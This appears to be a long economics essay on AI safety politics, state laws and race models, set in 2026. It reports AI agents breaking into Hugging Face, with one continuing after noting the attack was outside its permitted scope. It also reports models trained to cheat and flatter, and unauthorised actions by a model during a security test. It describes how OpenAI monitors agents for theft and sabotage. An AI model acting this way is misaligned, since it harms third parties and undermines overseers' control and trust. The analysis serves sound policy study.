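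By mid-October 2026 the group had spent $28.4 million, and it and its affiliates had over $20 million left, so some of the $100 million was probably promised but never paid. It received no new donations in the third quarter. A spokesman for Conway told Politico that Conway regretted contributing. In its largest reported campaign, the group spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

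Supporters of AI safety spent more on political races than many people expected. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates from both parties. The donors include researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had raised $11.7 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's AI safety law. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending.

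| To mid-October 2026 | Spending | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | $28.4 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Conway |
| AI safety groups and individual donors | $48 million | AI researchers, tech workers, Anthropic, other wealthy donors |

The totals are not strictly comparable, because the first covers one network and the second includes individuals' donations. Both stop about three weeks before the vote. Leading the Future says it has backed more than 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, and that serious regulation will need a broad coalition because it must win 60 Senate votes.

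Hashim concludes that voters overwhelmingly want regulation and that no amount of money can overcome this. He may be right about public opinion, but this was a weak test of the power of money, because the industry's group was short of donors and its opponents outspent it. Companies worth over a trillion dollars could easily afford to spend ten times as much in 2028.

AI money entered politics in 2026, as one would expect from *Power and Progress*, but it went to both sides. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began donating because he had seen the crypto industry sway candidates in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. The AI researchers who donated seem to have done so because they feared what their own industry was building.

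Anthropic may have mixed motives, as the large mill owners did in 1833. A safety law that Anthropic already largely complies with costs it little and may cost its rivals more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu counts regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, among the faults of the largest AI companies. A developer's support for a rule is a reason to check whether the rule also binds that developer, but it does not make the rule bad. A movement that relies on AI wealth is also weaker than one with millions of members, because a few donors can change their minds, as Conway and Brockman did.

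### State laws

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

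These laws came quickly by historical standards. California's took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas steamboat passengers waited 22 years for the weak law of 1838. Developers' opposition still shaped California's law. In 2024 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill by Wiener after technology companies lobbied heavily against it. Anthropic endorsed the milder law that followed.

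The main weakness of California's law is similar to that of the 1838 steamboat law. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. The Illinois audits are a step towards the system of 1852, because someone outside the company will check its work. How much good the audits do will depend on who pays the auditors and what standard they apply.

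The fines are small. Under the RAISE Act, a first violation can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The reporting duties probably matter more. They give journalists, investors and courts a record to compare with the company's promises, and a developer that breaks its own published framework may find it harder to defend itself if sued. British factory inspectors similarly used the reports of the 1830s and 1840s to argue for stronger laws.

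### Restrict first or correct later

Almost all of these safety laws followed the harm they were meant to prevent. In October 2026, Acemoglu and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, debated whether that is acceptable for AI, among other issues. Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on Twitter, and *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects them with Gans's replies. Gans is not hostile to Acemoglu's general approach. His earlier *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* praised *Power and Progress* for examining how power arises from persuasion.

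Acemoglu's case for restriction starts from how developers train their models. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues that developers teach models to cheat and flatter by rewarding high scores on narrow measures, such as completing tasks or pleasing users. His main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its permitted scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

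He calls the result "distorted intelligence". He suspects that each round of training for a particular task changes the whole model in ways that harm its behaviour elsewhere, though he says nobody can be sure. He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game and confining models to defined areas such as legal work.

Gans replies that a model can be both distorted and superintelligent, which is what AI safety researchers have long feared. This is a good objection to Acemoglu's diagnosis, but it hardly weakens the case for restriction, since a distorted model is more dangerous if it is also very capable. Gans objects mainly to the remedy, which he compares to treating AI like a laboratory pathogen. He argues that under such a rule most people would never have used AI, start-ups could not have entered the market, and only a few organisations could have experimented. He would rather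 let people use AI widely and correct problems as they appear, as societies do with human faults.

The choice depends largely on how bad the harm could get before anyone corrects it. Suppose a new use of AI is worth $10 billion a year, and a year of restricted testing would lower the chance of a serious failure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If the failure would cost $50 billion, testing prevents an expected loss of $4 billion and is not worth the delay. If it would cost $500 billion, testing prevents an expected loss of $40 billion and is worth the delay. If the harm would be irreversible, correcting it later is not an option.

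Gans's approach therefore suits a faulty tutoring program better than an agent that can break into other companies' computers. The history of steamboats is another reason not to rely on his approach too readily. Boiler explosions were highly visible, and each threatened only one boat and those near it, yet Congress took decades to respond properly. Societies do manage distorted people, as he says, but they use licences, locked doors and limits on what any one person may do, as well as punishment afterwards.

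Acemoglu argues that if AI will reshape jobs, politics and daily life, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and that leaving the decision to experts could be dangerous. He lists the reasons people give for leaving it to experts: voters are polarised, they do not understand AI, competition will discipline the developers, and the developers' leaders are enlightened enough to trust. He finds much of this unconvincing, and answers the point about polarisation by arguing that large challenges sometimes bring societies together.

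Gans concedes part of this in his answer to the first question. He writes that someone always chooses what a model is trained to do, and that at present those people work for AI developers. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without a public convention.

Democratic control and restricted use are separate proposals, however, and Acemoglu's case for one does not establish the other. Voters might choose looser rules than he would like, especially if they value the AI tools they already use. Democracies can also draw on both voters and experts. Public anger led to the steamboat law of 1838, which contained little engineering, but the law Congress passed in 1852 had both public support and engineering expertise behind it. Voters can decide how much risk they will accept from AI, but they will need inspectors who understand the models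 to check whether developers stay within that limit.

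## How the size of the prize changes incentives for safety

Inspectors would have less to do if developers had strong reasons of their own to be careful. Large expected profits are one such reason, because a disaster would end the profits.

Suppose that a developer without rivals spends x billion dollars on safety, and that the chance of a disaster is then 0.1 × e^(−0.2x). With no spending the chance is 10 per cent, and each extra $3.5 billion halves it. (This is an illustration with invented numbers.) If a disaster would cost the developer L billion dollars, its total expected cost is:

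x + L × 0.1 × e^(−0.2x)

This cost is lowest when the last dollar of safety spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, at x = 5 × ln(0.02L):

| Who decides | Loss in a disaster | Best safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $50 billion | $0 | 10% |
| Large developer | $500 billion | $11.5 billion | 1% |
| Very large developer | $5 trillion | $23.0 billion | 0.1% |
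| Society | $50 trillion | $34.5 billion | 0.01% |

A developer with more to lose spends more on safety. But a disaster would also hurt people who have no part in the decision, and this externality keeps the spending too low. After the large developer has spent its $11.5 billion, society still faces an expected loss of $500 billion. Another $23 billion would reduce that to $5 billion, but the developer won't spend it because its own expected loss would fall by less than $5 billion.

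*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why the usual corrections for this problem may be weak in AI. Customers pay more for a safer product only if they can tell it is safer, and few can judge the safety of a complex model. Liability law can make a company pay for harm to bystanders, but in 2019 it was unclear who would be liable for harm from autonomous systems.

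### Prize against stake

For a developer with rivals, delay can also reduce the chance of winning. Suppose three developers each have a $400 billion stake that they will keep whoever leads the market, and the leader also wins a $300 billion prize. With equal chances of winning, each expects $500 billion in total. If one of them spent another month on testing, the chance of a disaster would fall by half a percentage point, which is worth $2.5 billion to that developer. But its chance of winning would fall by two percentage points, which costs it $6 billion, so it skips the testing.

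If the same industry total of $1.5 trillion is divided more evenly, into stakes of $480 billion and a prize of $60 billion, the delay lowers the developer's expected winnings by only $1.2 billion, and the developer runs the tests. Multiplying all the dollar amounts by ten changes neither decision. Richer developers spend more money on safety, but their willingness to wait depends on how large the prize is relative to the stake.

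*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known early model of such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because caution slows it down. The developer with the highest score wins, and avoids a disaster with probability s. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and every other developer receives 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, is 1 when the winner takes everything and 0 when losing is as good as winning.

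If the developers know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up can then overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, for an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Losing gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would overtake. The chance of disaster is therefore 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a winner-takes-all race with the same lead.

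More competitors make large leads rarer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 23 per cent with two developers and 45 per cent with five.

### Li Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures the same conflict in months of delay. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N developers decides once what share x of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. More capability research brings a developer to the end sooner, after T months, but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, so the cumulative hazard H is higher. Each developer's payoff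 is:

U = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. The second factor discounts later income at r = 0.25 per cent a month. In the last factor, B is the developer's stake, Π is the prize and p is the developer's chance of winning it, which depends on who finishes first. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

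Let π be the prize's share of everything the industry expects to earn, Π ÷ (Π + NB). With three developers and π at a half, the prize is three times as large as each stake. Delaying by one month then costs a developer 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff: 0.25 per cent because its income arrives later, and 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win. But its own research causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only a third of what a delay by everyone would. It will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce cumulative hazard by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. In general:

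hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A reduction in hazard of that size would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 per cent to about 27. If one rule slowed all the developers equally, nobody would lose any chance of winning, and the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25 per cent. These are the results with three developers:

| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
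|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, prize is 75% of returns | 12.0% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Race, prize is 50% of returns | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, prize is 25% of returns | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Separate decisions, no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all developers | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the prize's share, with everything else fixed, lowers the hurdle from 8.3 to 4.5 per cent. In an industry that expects $3 trillion, the prize would fall from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion, and each stake would rise from $500 billion to $750 billion. Takeoff would last 29 months instead of 18. Gan finds that the best common rule that delays developers by no more than a year gives almost the same result, with a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. In this model, dividing the returns more evenly among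 developers improves safety about as much as a fairly strict speed limit.

Adding developers makes the race faster. If the prize stays three times as large as each stake, going from two developers to four raises the hurdle from 5.0 to 10.6 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 per cent. A single developer would face the same hurdle as an industry under a common rule, because it would have no rivals and would bear the industry's whole loss.

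### How much the numbers depend on assumptions

Gan assumes the inputs instead of estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the value of κ that produces this split. The model therefore shows how strongly developers would have to respond to a prize to race at that speed despite such a high risk, but it cannot show that a prize makes real developers hurry.

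The prize matters less when the risk is lower. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8 per cent. The prize then accounts for about 44 per cent of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65 per cent in the main case. The rest arises because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard. No value of κ reproduces the assumed race when the risk is below about 12 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent.

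The model also leaves out income from customers during takeoff. In the fastest race, research takes 95 per cent of compute and safety takes 5, which leaves none for customers. Real developers would probably keep some for them, because their payments cover much of the cost of the chips. The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and does not count the effects on everyone else, who would lose far more in a catastrophe but would also wait longer for better medicines and cheaper services if development slowed.

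The model fixes safety research at 5 per cent of compute, so it cannot show whether a larger prize changes safety budgets. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), lets that share vary, but only for a single developer under a regulator. In its model, moving compute from customers to safety early in the takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent when the initial risk is lower, without delaying new capabilities. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received in that period. So a developer could do a lot for safety without falling behind in research, but it would have to sell less.

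### When rivals can see each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a speed once and never react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

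Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, while going half as fast, so that safety research can keep up, would raise them by 5 per cent. Both firms are better off at the slower pace if racing brings a risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent a year. But one firm might still gain by pulling ahead while the other waits, so agreeing that the slower pace is better is not enough to ensure that both keep to it.

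Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low, and that racing cannot last when risk is high because each firm would rather hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. So does patience, because a firm that cares a lot about its profits ten years from now has more to lose from a disaster and from a rival's retaliation.

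This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which a voluntary promise to slow down would always collapse. The difference comes mainly from whether firms can respond to cheating. If each can see the other speed up and respond quickly, the threat of a race may keep both slow. But AI developers keep their newest models private for some time, and Fudenberg and Koh show that cheating becomes more attractive the longer rivals take to find out.

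Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men, then models two firms that can stop for good but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, because with a middling level of trust it can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop.

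*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races, with volunteers competing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

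The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so or if they had fallen behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was fairly consistent, but the effect of falling behind was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Players risked only their own setback, so the experiment provides little evidence about a catastrophe that would ruin everyone.

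### Everyday failures and slower adoption

Competition can encourage spending to reduce less serious risks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and reputation. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

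The developer, however, may spend too little. Suppose that $10 million of extra safety training would save five agencies $4 million each. The developer profits from the training only if it can recover more than half of that $20 million through higher fees. For this kind of safety, a developer that keeps more of the value it creates has a stronger incentive to invest. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards also raise investment, though very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

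Tsoy's results apply to mistakes like toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly exclude catastrophes. A business can see that its chatbot has upset customers and pay for a better one, but it cannot learn from repeated experience how likely a model is to escape human control. Most of the loss from such an escape would also fall on other people.

A society can also reduce risk by adopting AI more slowly, even if research continues at full speed. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued in 2024 that adoption should be gradual when a society learns about a technology's risks over time. Joshua Gans, by contrast, finds that if people learn mainly by using the technology, faster adoption is generally better. In 2026 the two sides disagreed, for a similar reason, about restricting AI. Waiting is useful if tests or research will reveal the danger in the meantime, and much less useful if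 only wide use would reveal it. Developers will tend to favour early adoption in both cases, since they earn the revenue and bear only part of the harm.

### Giving away the winnings

If a large prize makes developers hurry, one remedy is to shrink it. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinarily large profits.

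Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the Armstrong model. In the earlier race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner must now donate half its winnings to causes that every developer values at 70 cents in the dollar. Losing is less bad because the loser also benefits from the donations. The leader's safety level therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.68, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 32 per cent. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.41.

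The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers value each donated dollar at 70 cents. If they placed no value on donations, the clause would reduce the winner's and the loser's payoffs in the same proportion and leave safety unchanged. In the paper's main example, where two developers sign before they know who is ahead, both would promise to give everything away if they valued each donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Some founders might value donations that highly, but most shareholders probably would not.

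Under Gan's formula, a clause does better if it takes money from the prize but not from the stakes. Donating half the prize would reduce the prize's share of the industry's returns from a half to a third, and lower the hurdle from 8.3 to about 5.8 per cent, even if developers placed no value on the donations. Splitting that half equally among the three developers instead would lower the hurdle to 4.5 per cent, because the losers would also have more to protect.

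A promise like this does little unless everyone keeps it. Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only once all competitors have signed, so that no developer is disadvantaged by signing first. They find that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Collecting the money may be harder, since a company that wins the race could be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

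Publishing research would shrink the prize in another way. If every developer in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, mainly because nobody could get ahead. In practice, developers would publish late and leave things out, which would give them a reason to race again. Publishing would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the technology.

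### The White House Accord

The American government's main response to the safety failures of 2026 does not change the size of the prize. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company promises to set up internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties. It mentions that laws may follow, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

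Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much as before from speeding up. But it could make the race safer if the audits led to more safety work. In the model, if every developer raised safety's share of its compute from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though developers would respond by putting the other 75 per cent into capability research. That again leaves no compute for customers, so the real response would probably be smaller and the benefit larger.

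A fall of 21 percentage points is substantial, and Gan is too quick to call it small. But the accord does not require developers to spend five times as much on safety. The audits might also help by showing each company what its rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests this would make restraint easier, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results.

### Common limits on pace

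Two of the accord's signatories have called for limits on AI progress itself. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow down so that prevention could keep up. It also said that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and voluntary steps Anthropic was taking.

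OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, but that humanity must keep control. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

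The proposed limit on pace, if it bound everyone, would stop developers from gaining a lead by doing more research than the rule allows. The proposed limit on capability would let them race up to the limit, and after that the first developer to show that its safeguards were good enough would take the next step. This could make safety work a way to win, provided that someone independent judged the safeguards. Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for the capability limit, because further training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

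Developers may support common limits out of self-interest. In Gan's main case, each developer's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, because the industry is much more likely to survive. If the race carries only a 25 per cent risk, the common rule raises the expected payoff by about a fifth. Executives who think the danger is small therefore have much less reason to accept a long delay. These figures also leave out the sales they would lose while waiting.

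Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A rule that slows everyone equally would indeed tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason to have someone other than the leader write the rule, but a poor reason to have no rule, since whoever was ahead would also keep benefiting if the race continued.

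A developer that slowed down alone would achieve little. If one of Gan's three developers cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three followed the rule. A shared limit might need clearance under competition law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back. Gan suggests that the authorities could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that an exemption might do harm.

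An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and none of the results above account for them. If they were close behind, American developers would have less to gain from slowing down together, and the prize might include national power as well as profit.

### When concentrated returns help safety

Concentrated returns help safety most when a few developers have large incomes that do not depend on releasing the next model first. These developers have money for safety research, a lot to lose in a disaster and little reason to hurry. They can also watch each other more easily than twenty could. American nuclear utilities were in roughly this position when they began to inspect each other's plants after 1979.

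Concentration harms safety when most of the returns go to whoever is ahead, several developers are close to the lead, and none can see what the others are doing. Larger profits then harm safety further if they mainly increase the prize for being ahead.

Frontier AI in 2026 seems closer to the harmful case. Anthropic roughly breaks even and has few customers on long contracts, so much of its value depends on whether it stays ahead. But a lead in AI has often lasted only months, which weakens the incentive to race because a prize that the winner may soon lose is worth less. Askell and colleagues also note that companies that enter a market late sometimes do better than the pioneers.

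Locking in customers would make a leading developer's income more secure and give it less reason to hurry. But the years before that could be the most dangerous, because every developer would be competing for customers who might never switch again.

Taxes that spread the gains from AI more widely would also affect these incentives. A flat tax on all developers' profits would reduce the prize and the stakes by the same proportion, so in Gan's model it would not change the pace of research. A higher rate on the leader's exceptional profits would slow the race. Either tax would leave a developer with less to lose in a disaster. In the example with a single developer, halving a loss of $500 billion would cut safety spending by about $3.5 billion, unless the developer could deduct that spending from its taxable profits.

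## What AI developers spend on safety and who controls the decision

Economists who model the race to develop AI choose the safety budgets in their models. Real budgets are mostly secret, but Anthropic and OpenAI each published one figure in the summer of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic put safety work at about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the cost of new safety monitoring at roughly 20 per cent. The two figures can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different things.

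### What the percentages measure

Anthropic's figure is a share of the compute it uses for research and development, which excludes the compute that serves customers. OpenAI's figure is the compute it uses to monitor a model while the model works on a task with access to tools. This is about a fifth as much as the model itself uses, though the proportion varies a lot between tasks. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the whole record for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security limit, they page OpenAI's staff, who are supposed to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

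A 20 per cent monitoring overhead can take less or more compute than 6 per cent of research compute, depending on how much model use is monitored. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and development and 40 for customers. Six per cent of the research compute is 3.6 units. A 20 per cent overhead is 2 units if the developer monitors 10 units of model use, and 6 units if it monitors 30.

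OpenAI had also promised 20 per cent for safety in 2023, but of something else again:

| Figure | What counts as safety | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work in general | Compute for AI research and development | One week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring models as they work | The compute used by the models it monitors | August 2026 |
| OpenAI, 20% | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Promised over four years |

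OpenAI made the 2023 promise to a new group, the Superalignment team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never gave it anything close to a fifth of the compute. When Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, he said the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

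Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the promised compute would soon have been a small share of its total. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled every year, according to Epoch AI's figures. If its compute grew at the same rate, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would equal about 7 per cent of the total a year later and about 2 per cent after two years. OpenAI also planned to spread the promised compute over four years.

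Promising a constant share of current compute would avoid this problem. In the model of a single developer under a regulator, Gan found that committing to a share before knowing how useful safety research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, so it has to accept lower margins or cut something else. In Gan's model, the extra compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety work more time to catch up, but customers then wait longer for better models. If those models would be a very large improvement, it is better to take the compute from today's customers, but if the improvement would be modest, some should come from research too.

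### What a share of compute leaves out

Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). But Anthropic also points out that a small share of compute need not mean a small safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. For example, a researcher may spend a month working out why a model lied and use very few chips.

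Staff are the other large cost. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, nearly 3 per cent of the 5,300 people it employed in September. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the move costs $150 million a year, about as much as Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half. But those engineers would otherwise have been building products to sell, and good engineers are hard to replace.

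Human attention is scarcer still. Anthropic's figures for August cover more than a billion actions by its AI agents. An automatic system blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and people then review about 50 of those. AI therefore does most of the oversight at Anthropic, and doubling the compute for oversight would do little about the shortage of human reviewers.

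It is also hard to say which work counts as safety. Training models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and then helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would hold up if a law limited capability research and companies were tempted to relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss any real capability research. A developer that wants to look careful has the opposite incentive, to count doubtful cases as safety. The two approaches could therefore give quite different figures for the percentage of the same work that goes to safety.

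Auditing could narrow the range. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip type, hours and model for every job on their chips, then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. In an example without any slowdown, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the method could reliably detect a large cut in capability research but could miss a doubling of a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

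### Has safety work grown with revenue?

Safety spending has almost certainly grown in absolute terms. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times as much. Even if the share going to safety had fallen by nine-tenths, safety work would still have received about nine times as much money.

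It is much less clear whether the share has risen or fallen. Anthropic's 6 per cent comes from a single week, which ended before the company reported two serious incidents in late July, so the share may well have changed soon afterwards. Comparing two such weeks a year apart would give better evidence of a change than statements about priorities.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their team working on the safety of advanced AI had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. That is fast for a research team, but the compute that frontier developers used was at least tripling every year. The team's growth is good news if safety researchers need a roughly fixed amount of time to understand each new kind of model, but the team was falling behind if the work grows with the number and ability of the models.

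OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest case of safety spending that grows with the business, because its cost is a percentage of use. As OpenAI runs more agents, it pays for more monitoring without anyone approving a bigger budget. The cost also gives OpenAI a reason to make monitoring cheaper, which is useful but becomes dangerous if the cheaper detectors miss more.

### The price of stopping

Delaying a model may be the most expensive form of safety investment, and a delay is harder to misrepresent than a budget. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company stopped its own staff from using a model built for very long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

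OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face that month. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and safety research got priority. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

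OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion. If losing two weeks had delayed all of that growth by two weeks, the company would have earned about 6 per cent less in a quarter, or $0.6 billion. This is a rough upper estimate, and the real loss was probably smaller because customers could keep using the existing models.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government security test. The two pauses probably overlapped, so neither developer fell as far behind its closest rival as it would have by pausing alone.

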